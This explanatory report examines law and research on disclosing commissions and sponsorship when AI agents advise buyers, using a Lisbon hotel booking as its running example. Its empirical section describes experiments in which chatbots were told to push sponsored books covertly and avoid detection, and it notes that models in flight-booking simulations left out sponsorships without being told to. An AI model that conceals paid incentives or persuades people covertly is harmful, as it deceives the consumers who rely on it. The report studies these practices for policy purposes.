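British law on this point still closely resembles the EU directive. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair trading took effect in April 2025, prohibits misleading omissions, including hidden commercial intent. It describes the average consumer in the same way as the directive, and its list of banned practices also includes undisclosed paid editorial content. The list has no separate item for paid search rankings, so the general rules cover them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

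The CMA's best precedent for the Lisbon example comes from the regulations that the Act replaced. In 2019, after an investigation, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago formally committed to the CMA that, among other changes, they would tell people when the commission a hotel pays has affected its place in the search results. They didn't have to publish the commission rates.

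The advertising industry's own code goes further in one respect, because its disclosure rule applies even when the message is unlikely to change anyone's decision. The UK Code of Non-broadcast Advertising and Direct & Promotional Marketing requires advertisements to be "obviously identifiable as such", and suggests the heading "advertisement feature" for paid articles. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can't impose fines, but it can tell an advertiser to change or withdraw an advertisement.

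A label has to be specific. In 2016, the authority ruled on an article about laundry mishaps that the dye maker Dylon had paid for on the website BuzzFeed. The article carried Dylon's name and the words "Brand Publisher", but the authority found that this didn't make it clear enough that the article was an advertisement. Readers could see that Dylon was involved, but not that it had paid. A travel adviser that called the Harbour its "featured hotel" would have the same problem.

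### What the rules have in common

The next table compares when each set of rules requires disclosure, how and when it has to appear, and who is responsible.

| Rules | Trigger | Form | Timing | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Endorsement Guides | A connection that could affect the weight of a recommendation and that the audience wouldn't expect | Hard to miss, easy to understand | With the recommendation | Advertiser and endorser, sometimes an agency too |
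| US native advertising and search guidance | Paid content that people could take for an article or an unpaid result | Plain wording; in search, a visual cue as well | Before people click or rely on it | Advertiser, publisher or search company, depending on its role |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Commercial intent that isn't apparent, or payment for editorial content or ranking | Clear to the average consumer; no set wording | Before it can affect a decision | The trader, and anyone acting on its behalf |
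| EU Digital Services Act, Article 26 | An advertisement on an online platform | Prominent marking, with the advertiser and payer identified | In real time, on each advertisement | The platform |
| UK Act and advertising code | Hidden commercial intent, or an advertisement that isn't obviously one | Clear to the average consumer | Before or as people engage with it | Trader; under the code, often the publisher too |

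Article 26 covers every advertisement on a platform, but whether the other rules require disclosure depends largely on what the audience already understands. The Harbour's own chat agent would have little to disclose to the traveller if it used the hotel's name. Even if the hotel had told it to push the most expensive rooms, these rules wouldn't generally require it to say so, because people expect a seller to want a higher price. If the same agent called itself "Lisbon Stay Concierge" and appeared to compare hotels across the city, it would have to disclose that it works for the Harbour. The travel adviser has more to disclose than the hotel's agent in either case, because its customers have no reason to suspect that it earns a commission.

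The amount of the payment matters much less under these rules, although it can matter a great deal under other laws. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Marcus Johnson, who had bought a used car on credit. The lender had paid the dealer a commission of £1,650.95, 55 per cent of the total charge for the credit, and nobody had told Johnson the amount. The court held that the dealer had no duty of loyalty to Johnson, because it was plainly pursuing its own interest in selling a car. But it still found his relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large and partly because the paperwork had given a false impression of how the dealer chose the lender. Johnson would have learned very little about how much he stood to lose from a statement that the dealer "may receive a commission".

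## Do these rules apply when the reader is an AI agent?

These rules probably apply if a person ends up relying on what the agent read. If the promotion reaches only the software, it is unclear whether they apply. Legislators and regulators wrote the main consumer tests with human readers in mind, and no court seems to have applied them to a message that only an AI agent received. The law is much clearer for sellers, who are generally responsible for what their AI agents tell customers.

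If the Lisbon traveller had asked the adviser directly, the adviser would probably have broken the law by leaving out its commission. But the traveller's agent asked instead, so the adviser could argue that it misled nobody. And even if the adviser had disclosed the commission to the agent, the traveller might never have heard about it.

### Can a seller mislead a person through their software?

The American, European and British tests all concern a practice's effect on consumers. Here the consumer is the traveller, even if an agent reads the message, because the traveller pays for the hotel and stays there. If the agent books the wrong hotel because it wasn't told about the commission, the traveller pays for a choice based on incomplete information. An adviser that offers its services to buyers' agents also knows that people will pay for what it recommends.

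The UK CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) similarly states that UK consumer law applies "whether decisions are made by people or by AI", and that the effect on consumers' decisions matters more than the novelty of the technology. However, its examples concern businesses whose AI misleads their own customers, rather than businesses that send misleading messages to a customer's AI.

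The opposing argument rests on the wording of the tests. In European law, the average consumer is observant and circumspect, which are human qualities. A language model might read every line of a long contract and still miss an implication that most travellers would catch. A court would have to decide whose understanding counts: the agent's, that of an average person reading the same text, or the traveller's after reading the agent's summary. These can differ, since a commission notice in a data field could be plain to the agent and invisible to a person looking at the page.

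Some UK rules on misleading conduct also require, as the law firm Cooley points out, that the conduct led a consumer to make a different "transactional decision". But a traveller who tells an agent to find and book a hotel may make their only decision before the adviser has sent anything. A court could still treat the booking as the traveller's decision, carried out by the software. The ban on undisclosed paid articles avoids this problem because it applies without proof that the article changed anyone's decision. The ban has not been tested on a version of an article that a publisher serves only to AI crawlers.

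The strength of a consumer-law case against the adviser therefore depends on what the traveller's agent does next.

| What the agent does with the recommendation | Position under consumer law |
|---|---|
| Repeats it to the traveller, who approves the booking | The strongest case: a person received the misleading advice second-hand and acted on it |
| Uses it to drop the Garden, then shows the traveller the remaining hotels | Arguable: the traveller makes a real choice, but from a list that the advice has narrowed |
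| Books the Harbour and reports afterwards | Arguable but untested: the traveller bears the cost without having read anything beforehand |
| Books the Harbour for a company's staff | Outside the EU's consumer directive, though rules on advertising to businesses may apply |

In the United States, the FTC could also act without showing that a reader was misled, because the FTC Act also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A traveller who couldn't see the commission could hardly have avoided its effects. The FTC would still have to show that travellers were likely to lose something substantial, which is difficult if the Harbour is a decent hotel at a fair price.

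### Does telling the agent count as telling the buyer?

Suppose the adviser's reply does include the sentence "We earn a commission if you book the Harbour." The traveller's agent books the hotel but leaves this sentence out of its report. When the traveller complains, the adviser answers that it told the traveller's agent.

If the agent were human, this would often be a good answer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Three of its sections govern what the principal counts as knowing:

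- Under section 5.02, a notification given to an agent is effective against the principal if the agent has authority to receive it, or reasonably appears to.
- Under section 5.03, a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know counts as known to the principal if it is material to the agent's duties. This is imputed notice.
- Section 5.04 makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal.

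A 2018 case about roof shingles, *Dye v. Tamko*, shows how far imputed notice can go. The manufacturer printed its terms of sale on the packaging, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. According to a summary by the American Law Institute, a federal appeals court held that when the homeowners' roofers opened the packages, the roofers' notice of the terms counted as the homeowners' notice, so the clause bound the homeowners. The traveller could be in much the same position if the agent opened a message containing the commission notice and never passed the notice on.

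The rule applies even if the agent neglected its duty to tell the principal. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land, but buys it without telling her. Isabella then owns the land subject to that claim, as if she had known. DeMott justifies the rule partly by arguing that, without it, an agent may keep quiet about facts that the principal would prefer not to know. That argument fits the Lisbon case poorly, since most travellers would want to know about the commission.

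The exception for adverse agents is narrow. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering conduct that is "entirely adverse to the principal". If the company running the traveller's agent also takes money from the Harbour, and has set the agent to discard commission notices, the traveller could argue that the agent was working for the other side. But the agent also found a hotel near the conference and within the budget, so it was not working entirely against the traveller. Section 5.04 also refers to the agent's intent. A court would have trouble finding intent in a program, and would probably look at the company's intentions instead.

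Even when the exception applies, the Restatement imputes notice if this is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith. An adviser that knew the traveller's agent was discarding its notices could not rely on this protection.

### Is software an agent in law?

All of these rules assume that the agent is a person, which in law can include a company but not a computer program. DeMott writes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that common law treats an "electronic agent" as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. DeMott was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, so this view carries weight. On this view, section 5.03 doesn't apply directly to the traveller's AI agent. That may not help the traveller much, though, since a notice that reaches someone's fax machine has arguably reached that person.

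An article in Communications of the ACM argues that the law should treat suitably sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect both the people who use them and the people who deal with them. This change could help the traveller by bringing in an agent's duty of loyalty, but it would also strengthen the adviser's claim that the traveller had been told.

A less radical approach is to borrow from agency law without giving software legal status. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyse problems of discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent, both of which are central to the legal concept of agency.

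A court could also treat the company that runs the traveller's agent as the legal agent. The court would then have to decide two questions that are open to argument: whether a customer of a mass-market service controls the company, and whether the company "knows" every sentence that passes through its servers.

Even successful imputation might not protect the adviser from a regulator. Section 5.03 concerns legal relations between the principal and an outsider, such as whether a contract term binds the traveller. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers, and expects disclosures to be easy for people to see. It could accept that the traveller has to pay for the room and still find the adviser's disclosure inadequate.

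### Electronic agents in contract law

American contract law dealt with automated buyers and sellers a quarter-century ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a record without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent took part, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

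So where these laws apply, the traveller would have little chance of getting out of the booking just because software made it. According to DeMott, the official commentary to the model law calls the electronic agent a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. This matches her account of the common law.

The model law also helps the adviser on disclosure. If the parties have agreed to deal electronically, a record generally counts as received once it enters a system the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process. No individual has to know it has arrived. The adviser could argue that its commission notice met this test.

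But receiving a record is different from understanding it, and the model law leaves other legal requirements in place. It establishes that programs can make contracts, but not whether a statement to a program is enough under consumer law. It also doesn't prevent the traveller from challenging the contract on ordinary grounds such as misrepresentation.

### When a machine can receive a false statement

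British criminal law addresses machine recipients more directly. Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if someone submits it to any system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications (with or without human intervention)".

Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought the law unclear on this point but considered a special provision unnecessary. Parliament included one anyway. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They explain that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because its only recipient was "a machine or a piece of software".

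The traveller's agent fits this description easily. Suppose the operator has instructed the adviser to tell other agents that no hotel pays for its recommendations, knowing this is false. If the operator acted dishonestly and wanted the €51 commission, this could be fraud even if the traveller's agent ignored the statement and booked the Garden. The offence doesn't require anyone to have gained or lost money.

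The adviser in the Lisbon case has only kept quiet, which is much harder to prosecute. The Act does cover implied representations, and a prosecutor could argue that an adviser who offers a neutral-sounding comparison implies that it has no stake in the result. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that a person or company was dishonest. In the flight-booking simulations by Wu and colleagues, models usually left out the sponsorship without being told to. If the adviser's model did the same, its operator might have been careless rather than dishonest.

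Section 3 covers silence explicitly, but only where someone fails to tell "another person" something they already have a legal duty to disclose, so it can't supply the missing disclosure duty. Because of that wording, and because it has no provision for machines like section 2(5), it may not cover a failure to tell software at all. These offences apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland.

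### Rules on disclosing that one is an AI

Some newer laws require AI systems to identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

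Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that may deal with people while making bookings or negotiating contracts must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with a person, it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), lists this treatment of agents among the final version's additions and clarifications.

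The second disclosure comes close to commercial transparency. If the Harbour's agent calls itself "Lisbon Stay Concierge", it would have to tell a person that it works for the Harbour. The travel adviser would name the company that operates it, but could leave out who pays that company. The legal basis is also open to challenge, because Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

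Conversations between agents may fall outside the rule. The European Commission excludes background exchanges between AI systems when their output is not intended to reach a person. The adviser's recommendation is a borderline case, because it goes to software but will probably reach the traveller in a summary. The Commission also states that a machine-readable mark that people can't perceive isn't enough to satisfy Article 50(1).

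Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks showing that it came from an AI. The marks don't have to disclose whether anyone paid for the content, and the requirement may not apply to conversations between AI agents. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), purely machine-to-machine communications are exempt.

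California's 2019 bot law deals more directly with sales. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone online while misleading them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the speaker is a bot is enough to comply. According to Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting With a Bot?*, the law protects "consumers and other covered entities", so it isn't limited to individuals. That could help a company whose staff deal with a bot, but it is less clear that messaging the company's software counts as communicating with the company.

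Customers of the weight-loss app Noom relied partly on this law in a case that ended in a settlement valued at $56 million. They alleged that Noom had promised them human coaches and given them bots. The Lisbon adviser could avoid that kind of complaint by introducing itself as an AI, but the bot law still wouldn't require it to mention the Harbour's commission.

### Who is responsible for a promoting agent

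An operator usually can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses they are responsible for what an AI agent does "in the same way" as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it shows how the regulator interprets binding laws.

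One of the CMA's examples is close to the travel adviser. A comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and recommend deals. The CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The Harbour's commission is such a link. The example makes clear who must disclose, but it assumes the customer is using the service directly, so it leaves open whether telling the customer's agent is enough.

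The same guidance could also apply to the company behind the traveller's own agent, which provides a service to the traveller. If the adviser disclosed its commission but the agent's report left this out, the traveller could argue that the report was misleading. *Agentic AI and consumers* recommends training shopping agents to disclose important information, including "limitations, incentives and affiliations". This most naturally refers to the agent's own incentives, but an adviser's commission may be just as important to the buyer.

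Courts and legislators elsewhere have also held firms responsible for what their bots say. A tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could get, although the airline's published policy contradicted the chatbot. According to Perkins Coie, the tribunal reasoned that the customer had no cause to double-check the chatbot's answer. Under Utah's 2024 law on AI, a company cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that a bot made the statement.

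Treating software as a tool, as DeMott does, would make an operator's liability even stricter than treating it as an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid liability if an employee goes on a "frolic" unrelated to the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program doesn't give its user the same excuse, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction.

### Claims by competing businesses

The Garden loses a booking whenever undisclosed payments send a traveller to the Harbour, so it may have more reason to sue than the traveller does. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets businesses, but not consumers, sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising that damage their sales or reputation.

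*Ariix v. NutriSearch* is a useful precedent for cases about paid intermediaries. NutriSearch published a guide that rated nutritional supplements, and presented it as independent. Ariix, a supplement maker, alleged that a rival was secretly paying for favourable treatment. In 2021, a federal appeals court revived the lawsuit. The court treated the ratings as opinions, but held that the guide's claims of independence could be false statements of fact.

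The Garden would therefore have a much better case if the adviser had called its advice independent than if it had just not disclosed the commission. The Garden would also have to show that the statements were commercial advertising or promotion, which usually means showing they reached a substantial part of the market. Thousands of similar replies to different buyers' agents might meet that test.

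European law gives businesses some protection as well. The EU's 2006 directive on misleading advertising covers advertising likely to deceive "the persons to whom it is addressed or whom it reaches", where this could affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. Those persons can be businesses, so the directive could help a company that books hotels for its staff. Because the directive refers to "persons", it is still unclear whether it covers a message that reaches only software.

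In American cases about statements that are misleading but not plainly false, businesses often use consumer surveys to show how an audience understood an advertisement. A survey of travellers would help little if none of them had seen the adviser's message. The Garden could instead run the same buyer's agent many times, with and without the claim of independence, and compare the bookings. That would show whether the claim changed the agent's choice, but a court would still have to accept that changing a program's choice can amount to deceiving its user.

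## Do people notice sponsored content, and do labels change what they do?

People often miss sponsored labels, and some who see one don't realise it means a seller has paid. People who understand the label may still buy the product. In experiments, clearer labels have reduced clicks on search advertisements, increased calls to restaurants that advertised, and made no clear difference when an AI chatbot sold the product.

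Noticing a label, understanding it and acting on it are separate outcomes. A traveller might notice the word "partner" beside the Harbour hotel but misread it as a mark of quality. Another might understand that the hotel pays a commission and book it anyway because the rooms are quiet. In that case the disclosure has worked, even though it hasn't changed the booking.

### Recognising a paid article

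*Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) reports two experiments on whether readers recognise native advertising. One involved 242 American adults and 12 versions of a news page, according to a review of this research in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016). Readers recognised the advertising more often when the disclosure was in the middle or at the bottom of the page, and when it used the word "advertising" or "sponsored".

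According to the trade site Netimperative, readers were seven times more likely to identify an article as paid content if it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". Eye-tracking showed that 40 per cent of readers noticed a disclosure at the top of the page, 60 per cent noticed one at the bottom, and 90 per cent noticed one in an outlined box in the middle. Publishers commonly put the label at the top, where readers may skip past it to the story.

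Even the better wording leaves many people confused. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) note that many readers who notice the word "sponsored" don't understand that it refers to paid advertising. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a paid blog article labelled "sponsored content" (Sahni and Nair also describe this study), and 27 per cent thought a reporter or editor had written it. That minority may be large enough for the FTC to consider the article deceptive despite its label.

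Publishers have a reason to prefer weak labels. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers who recognised the advertising generally judged it more negatively. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, also found that readers often failed to recognise native advertising despite a disclosure. Readers' opinions of the publisher fell as well, and they fell further for online publishers than for long-established ones.

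### Labels in search results

Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, tested whether a plainer label would change what people click. They asked participants to find websites selling a particular inflatable mattress and to look up treatments for leukaemia. The researchers' software changed the labels on real search results, so that some people saw "Sponsored links", some "Ads" and some "Paid Advertisement".

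Edelman and Gilchrist analysed 449 of the 723 people who finished, mainly excluding those who had searched in another window or had seen no advertisements. After adjusting for participants' age, education, income and other characteristics, they estimated that people clicked 25 per cent fewer advertisements under "Paid Advertisement" than under "Sponsored links", and 27 per cent fewer than under "Ads". Without the adjustment, the reductions were only 18 and 4 per cent (1.90 clicks per person, against 2.31 and 1.99). Such adjustments shouldn't normally matter this much in a randomised experiment, so the larger figures should be treated with some caution.

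People in the experiment who saw "Paid Advertisement" were also more accurate when they later reported how many advertisements they had clicked. This suggests that they had recognised the advertisements, and weren't simply put off by an unfamiliar phrase. The researchers could not detect a difference between "Ads" and "Sponsored links". They also cite a search user who said "sponsored sounds like charity" in an interview from 2003.

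Sahni and Nair's own experiment was much larger and measured something closer to a sale. In 2014 they worked with Zomato, a restaurant search service, and randomly assigned 265,975 users of its app to one of six versions. One version had no advertisements, and the others inserted a paid listing for one of 622 restaurants. The listing had no label, the label "Ad" or "Sponsored", or one of those labels with a bright highlight. They recorded whether the user called the restaurant through the app.

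| Version of the app | Calls to the advertised restaurant per 100,000 users |
|---|---|
| No advertisement | 30 |
| Paid listing, no label | 31 |
| "Ad" | 68 |
| "Sponsored" | 52 |
| "Ad" with highlight | 47 |
| "Sponsored" with highlight | 58 |

Paid restaurant listings brought in many extra calls when they were labelled as ads, and almost none when they weren't. In a later paper, Sahni and Nair (2020) estimated that disclosure increased calls by 77 per cent. They argue that people treat advertising as a signal, because a restaurant that pays to advertise may expect to satisfy its customers. Adding a highlight or changing "Ad" to "Sponsored" made no detectable difference, so users don't seem to have overlooked the ordinary labels.

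Calls were rare, so these rates come from only a few dozen calls in each group. Sahni and Nair also warn that the result may not hold for irrelevant or annoying advertisements, since the ones they studied matched what people were already searching for. The signal may be weaker in the Lisbon case. A restaurant that buys advertising in advance loses money if nobody comes, but the Harbour pays its 15 per cent only after someone books.

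The two search experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because Edelman and Gilchrist counted clicks on advertisements while Sahni and Nair counted calls. On Zomato, the extra calls came almost entirely from people who saw the advertisement and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing. A label could therefore reduce clicks on an advertisement without reducing the advertiser's sales.

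### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

People can compare a labelled search listing with others on the page, but someone who asks an adviser for help usually knows less than the adviser and has to decide how far to trust the answer. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave such a person worse off.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, describes how the experiment worked. Students at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students advised them, having handled the jars and learned the range of possible values. The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers worked under one of three arrangements:

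- They earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and the estimator knew this.
- They earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimator knew this.
- They earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimator didn't know.

The estimators did best when their advisers also wanted accuracy. They did worse when advisers had an undisclosed conflict, and worst when they knew about the conflict. This was because advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimators had been warned, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to an estimate and the estimator takes off only $2 in response, the estimator ends up $2 further from the truth.

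Cain and colleagues suggest two motives for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead, or they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. The researchers tested both explanations in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

Robertson repeated the listeners' half of the experiment online, using photographs of jars and simulated advice based on the averages from the original study. People's guesses were off by an average of $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure, and $6.49 with biased advice and a disclosure. These results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Because Robertson supplied the more exaggerated advice in the disclosure group, the replication confirms that listeners discount the advice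 too little but doesn't test whether disclosure makes advisers more biased.

The size of these errors also depends on the benchmark. Robertson, like the original researchers, used what advisers with no conflict of interest thought the jars were worth. If the benchmark is instead the coins' true value, undisclosed bias did almost no harm, because people tended to guess too low and the inflated advice happened to correct this.

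In Robertson's experiments, disclosure helped people when they could also get advice from someone unbiased. A warning about one adviser is more useful to someone who can turn to another. The Lisbon traveller's agent could easily consult a second adviser, but that adviser might also earn an undisclosed commission.

Researchers still disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find benefits and others suggest feedback, penalties or social norms can reduce the harm. They argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the biased advice, which leaves the patient with much less evidence of the bias.

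Studies of medicine also suggest that people's responses depend on the kind of financial interest disclosed. In an experiment by Weinfurt and colleagues, cited by Robertson, people were asked whether they would join a hypothetical clinical trial. They were less willing to join if the researchers disclosed owning part of a company with an interest in the trial, but not if the researchers disclosed receiving a payment for each patient. Disclosure doesn't necessarily change what experts do. In another study that Robertson cites, disclosed conflicts of interest made no significant difference to how likely doctors were to prescribe a drug after reading research about it.

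### When an AI chatbot does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested labels on something closer to the Lisbon adviser. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so they were no better or worse on average than the rest.

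Some participants used an ordinary search page, which put sponsored books at the top without a label. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each search, the chatbot received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The researchers gave it one of four sets of instructions:

- **Placement only:** ignore the sponsorship. The sponsored book still appeared first.
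- **Persuasion:** push the sponsored book strongly, and never reveal that it is sponsored.
- **Labelled persuasion:** push it just as strongly, but openly. Participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" beside them.
- **Concealed persuasion:** push it, but subtly enough that the participant won't notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score in the next table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

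| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book was nearly triple the share on the search page. The chat format alone had little effect, since just placing the book first in a chat gave results close to those of ordinary search. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

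Adding the warning and label reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so they may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. But even a reduction of 15.2 points would have left the share at 46 per cent, far higher than with placement alone. The comparison is slightly weaker than a single randomised experiment because the researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the others.

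The detection scores are harder to interpret because participants were asked about bias, not whether they had seen a label. Someone who read "Sponsored", understood it and thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have scored zero. So the 35.1 per cent in the labelled version doesn't mean that only about a third of people noticed the labels.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its persuasion, the detection score fell to 9.5 per cent. But 40.7 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, 20.5 percentage points fewer than when the chatbot was openly enthusiastic. A seller using this approach would lose some sales but be less likely to be caught.

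People didn't seem to regret their choices much. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep theirs as anyone else. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the labelled one. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

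Low stakes may help explain why the label had so little effect. Every sponsored book was among the five closest matches to the participant's request, so participants lost almost nothing by accepting the chatbot's suggestion. A traveller paying €340 for a hotel might take a label more seriously. The study covered only e-books, and the researchers don't know whether its results would hold for expensive purchases.

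Another reason may be how the chatbots persuaded people. They praised the sponsored book and either added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Salvi and colleagues found that playing down the alternatives in these ways was the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice, although this is a correlation, since the researchers did not control when the chatbots did it. In the labelled version, the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

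### Which causes are human

Some of these failures come from the limits of human attention. A reader can miss a label at the top of a page, but an agent that receives the page as text processes the label with everything else, if the text includes it. Unfamiliar wording may also be less of a problem for agents. The word "sponsored" probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model is unlikely to confuse it with charity. A phrase such as "brand voice" could still mislead an agent because it doesn't mention payment.

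Social pressure also leads some people to follow advice they have stopped trusting. A patient who turns down a drug trial after the doctor discloses a financial interest, for example, may seem to be accusing the doctor of corruption. The traveller's agent has no such relationship with the adviser to protect, but developers train models to be agreeable, which might have a similar effect.

The moral permission that human advisers feel after disclosing a conflict of interest may not carry over to software either, but strategic exaggeration easily could. If bookings fell after the Lisbon adviser began disclosing commissions, its operator could instruct the model to recommend the Harbour more forcefully.

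Even a perfectly attentive reader would face other problems. Robertson's participants knew that their adviser wanted a high guess, but not how many dollars to take off. The traveller's agent wouldn't know how much to adjust for the €51 either, if it learned about it. A label on the Harbour also wouldn't reveal that the adviser had been unfairly lukewarm about the Garden.

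## Can an AI agent recognise a commercial motive and discount for it?

Language models can discount a recommendation fairly sensibly when someone tells them what the speaker stands to gain. They do much worse with realistic sales messages, and models released in 2026 still tend to follow another agent's bad advice. Detection software can catch some unlabelled advertising, but it relies on how a text reads, which may not show whether anyone paid for it.

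Vigilance means adjusting how much one believes a message based on the speaker's motives and incentives. An agent can err by believing a paid adviser too readily or by dismissing good advice because somebody profits from it. To test for vigilance, researchers need a standard for how much a motive should count.

### How much should a commission count?

Before their flight-booking simulations, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models against a mathematical standard that Oktar and colleagues had developed for human listeners. In this rational model, a speaker chooses words for their effect on what the listener does. The speaker values each possible action a by combining two rewards:

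R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

R_L is the listener's reward and R_S is the speaker's. The weight λ is how much the speaker cares about the listener, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic).

The speaker expects the listener to take the message at face value, and tends to choose the message that leads to the higher joint reward. A second number, β, sets how consistently it does so. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always chooses the message with the higher reward. A vigilant listener knows all this and judges the product by comparing how likely the speaker would be to send the same message if the product were good and if it were bad.

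To apply this to the Lisbon case, suppose the Harbour is either good for the traveller (+1) or bad (−1), and the traveller's agent considers the two equally likely. The adviser knows which is true and can say "book" or "skip". Skipping is worth 0 to both sides, λ is 0.5 and β is 4. If the adviser expects the agent to do as it says, the probability that it says "book" is

P("book") = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 · R_joint))

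For an unpaid adviser, R_S is 0. The joint reward from a booking is then 0.5 if the hotel is good and −0.5 if it is bad, so the adviser says "book" with probability 0.88 for a good hotel and 0.12 for a bad one. After hearing "book", the agent should put the chance that the hotel is good at 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

Now suppose the agent knows that the adviser earns a commission worth 3, three times what a good hotel is worth to the traveller. The joint reward becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 for a good hotel and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 for a bad one. The adviser says "book" with probability 0.9997 if the hotel is good and 0.982 if it is bad. After a "book" recommendation, the chance that the hotel is good is 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.982), or about 0.50, so the recommendation gives the agent almost no information.

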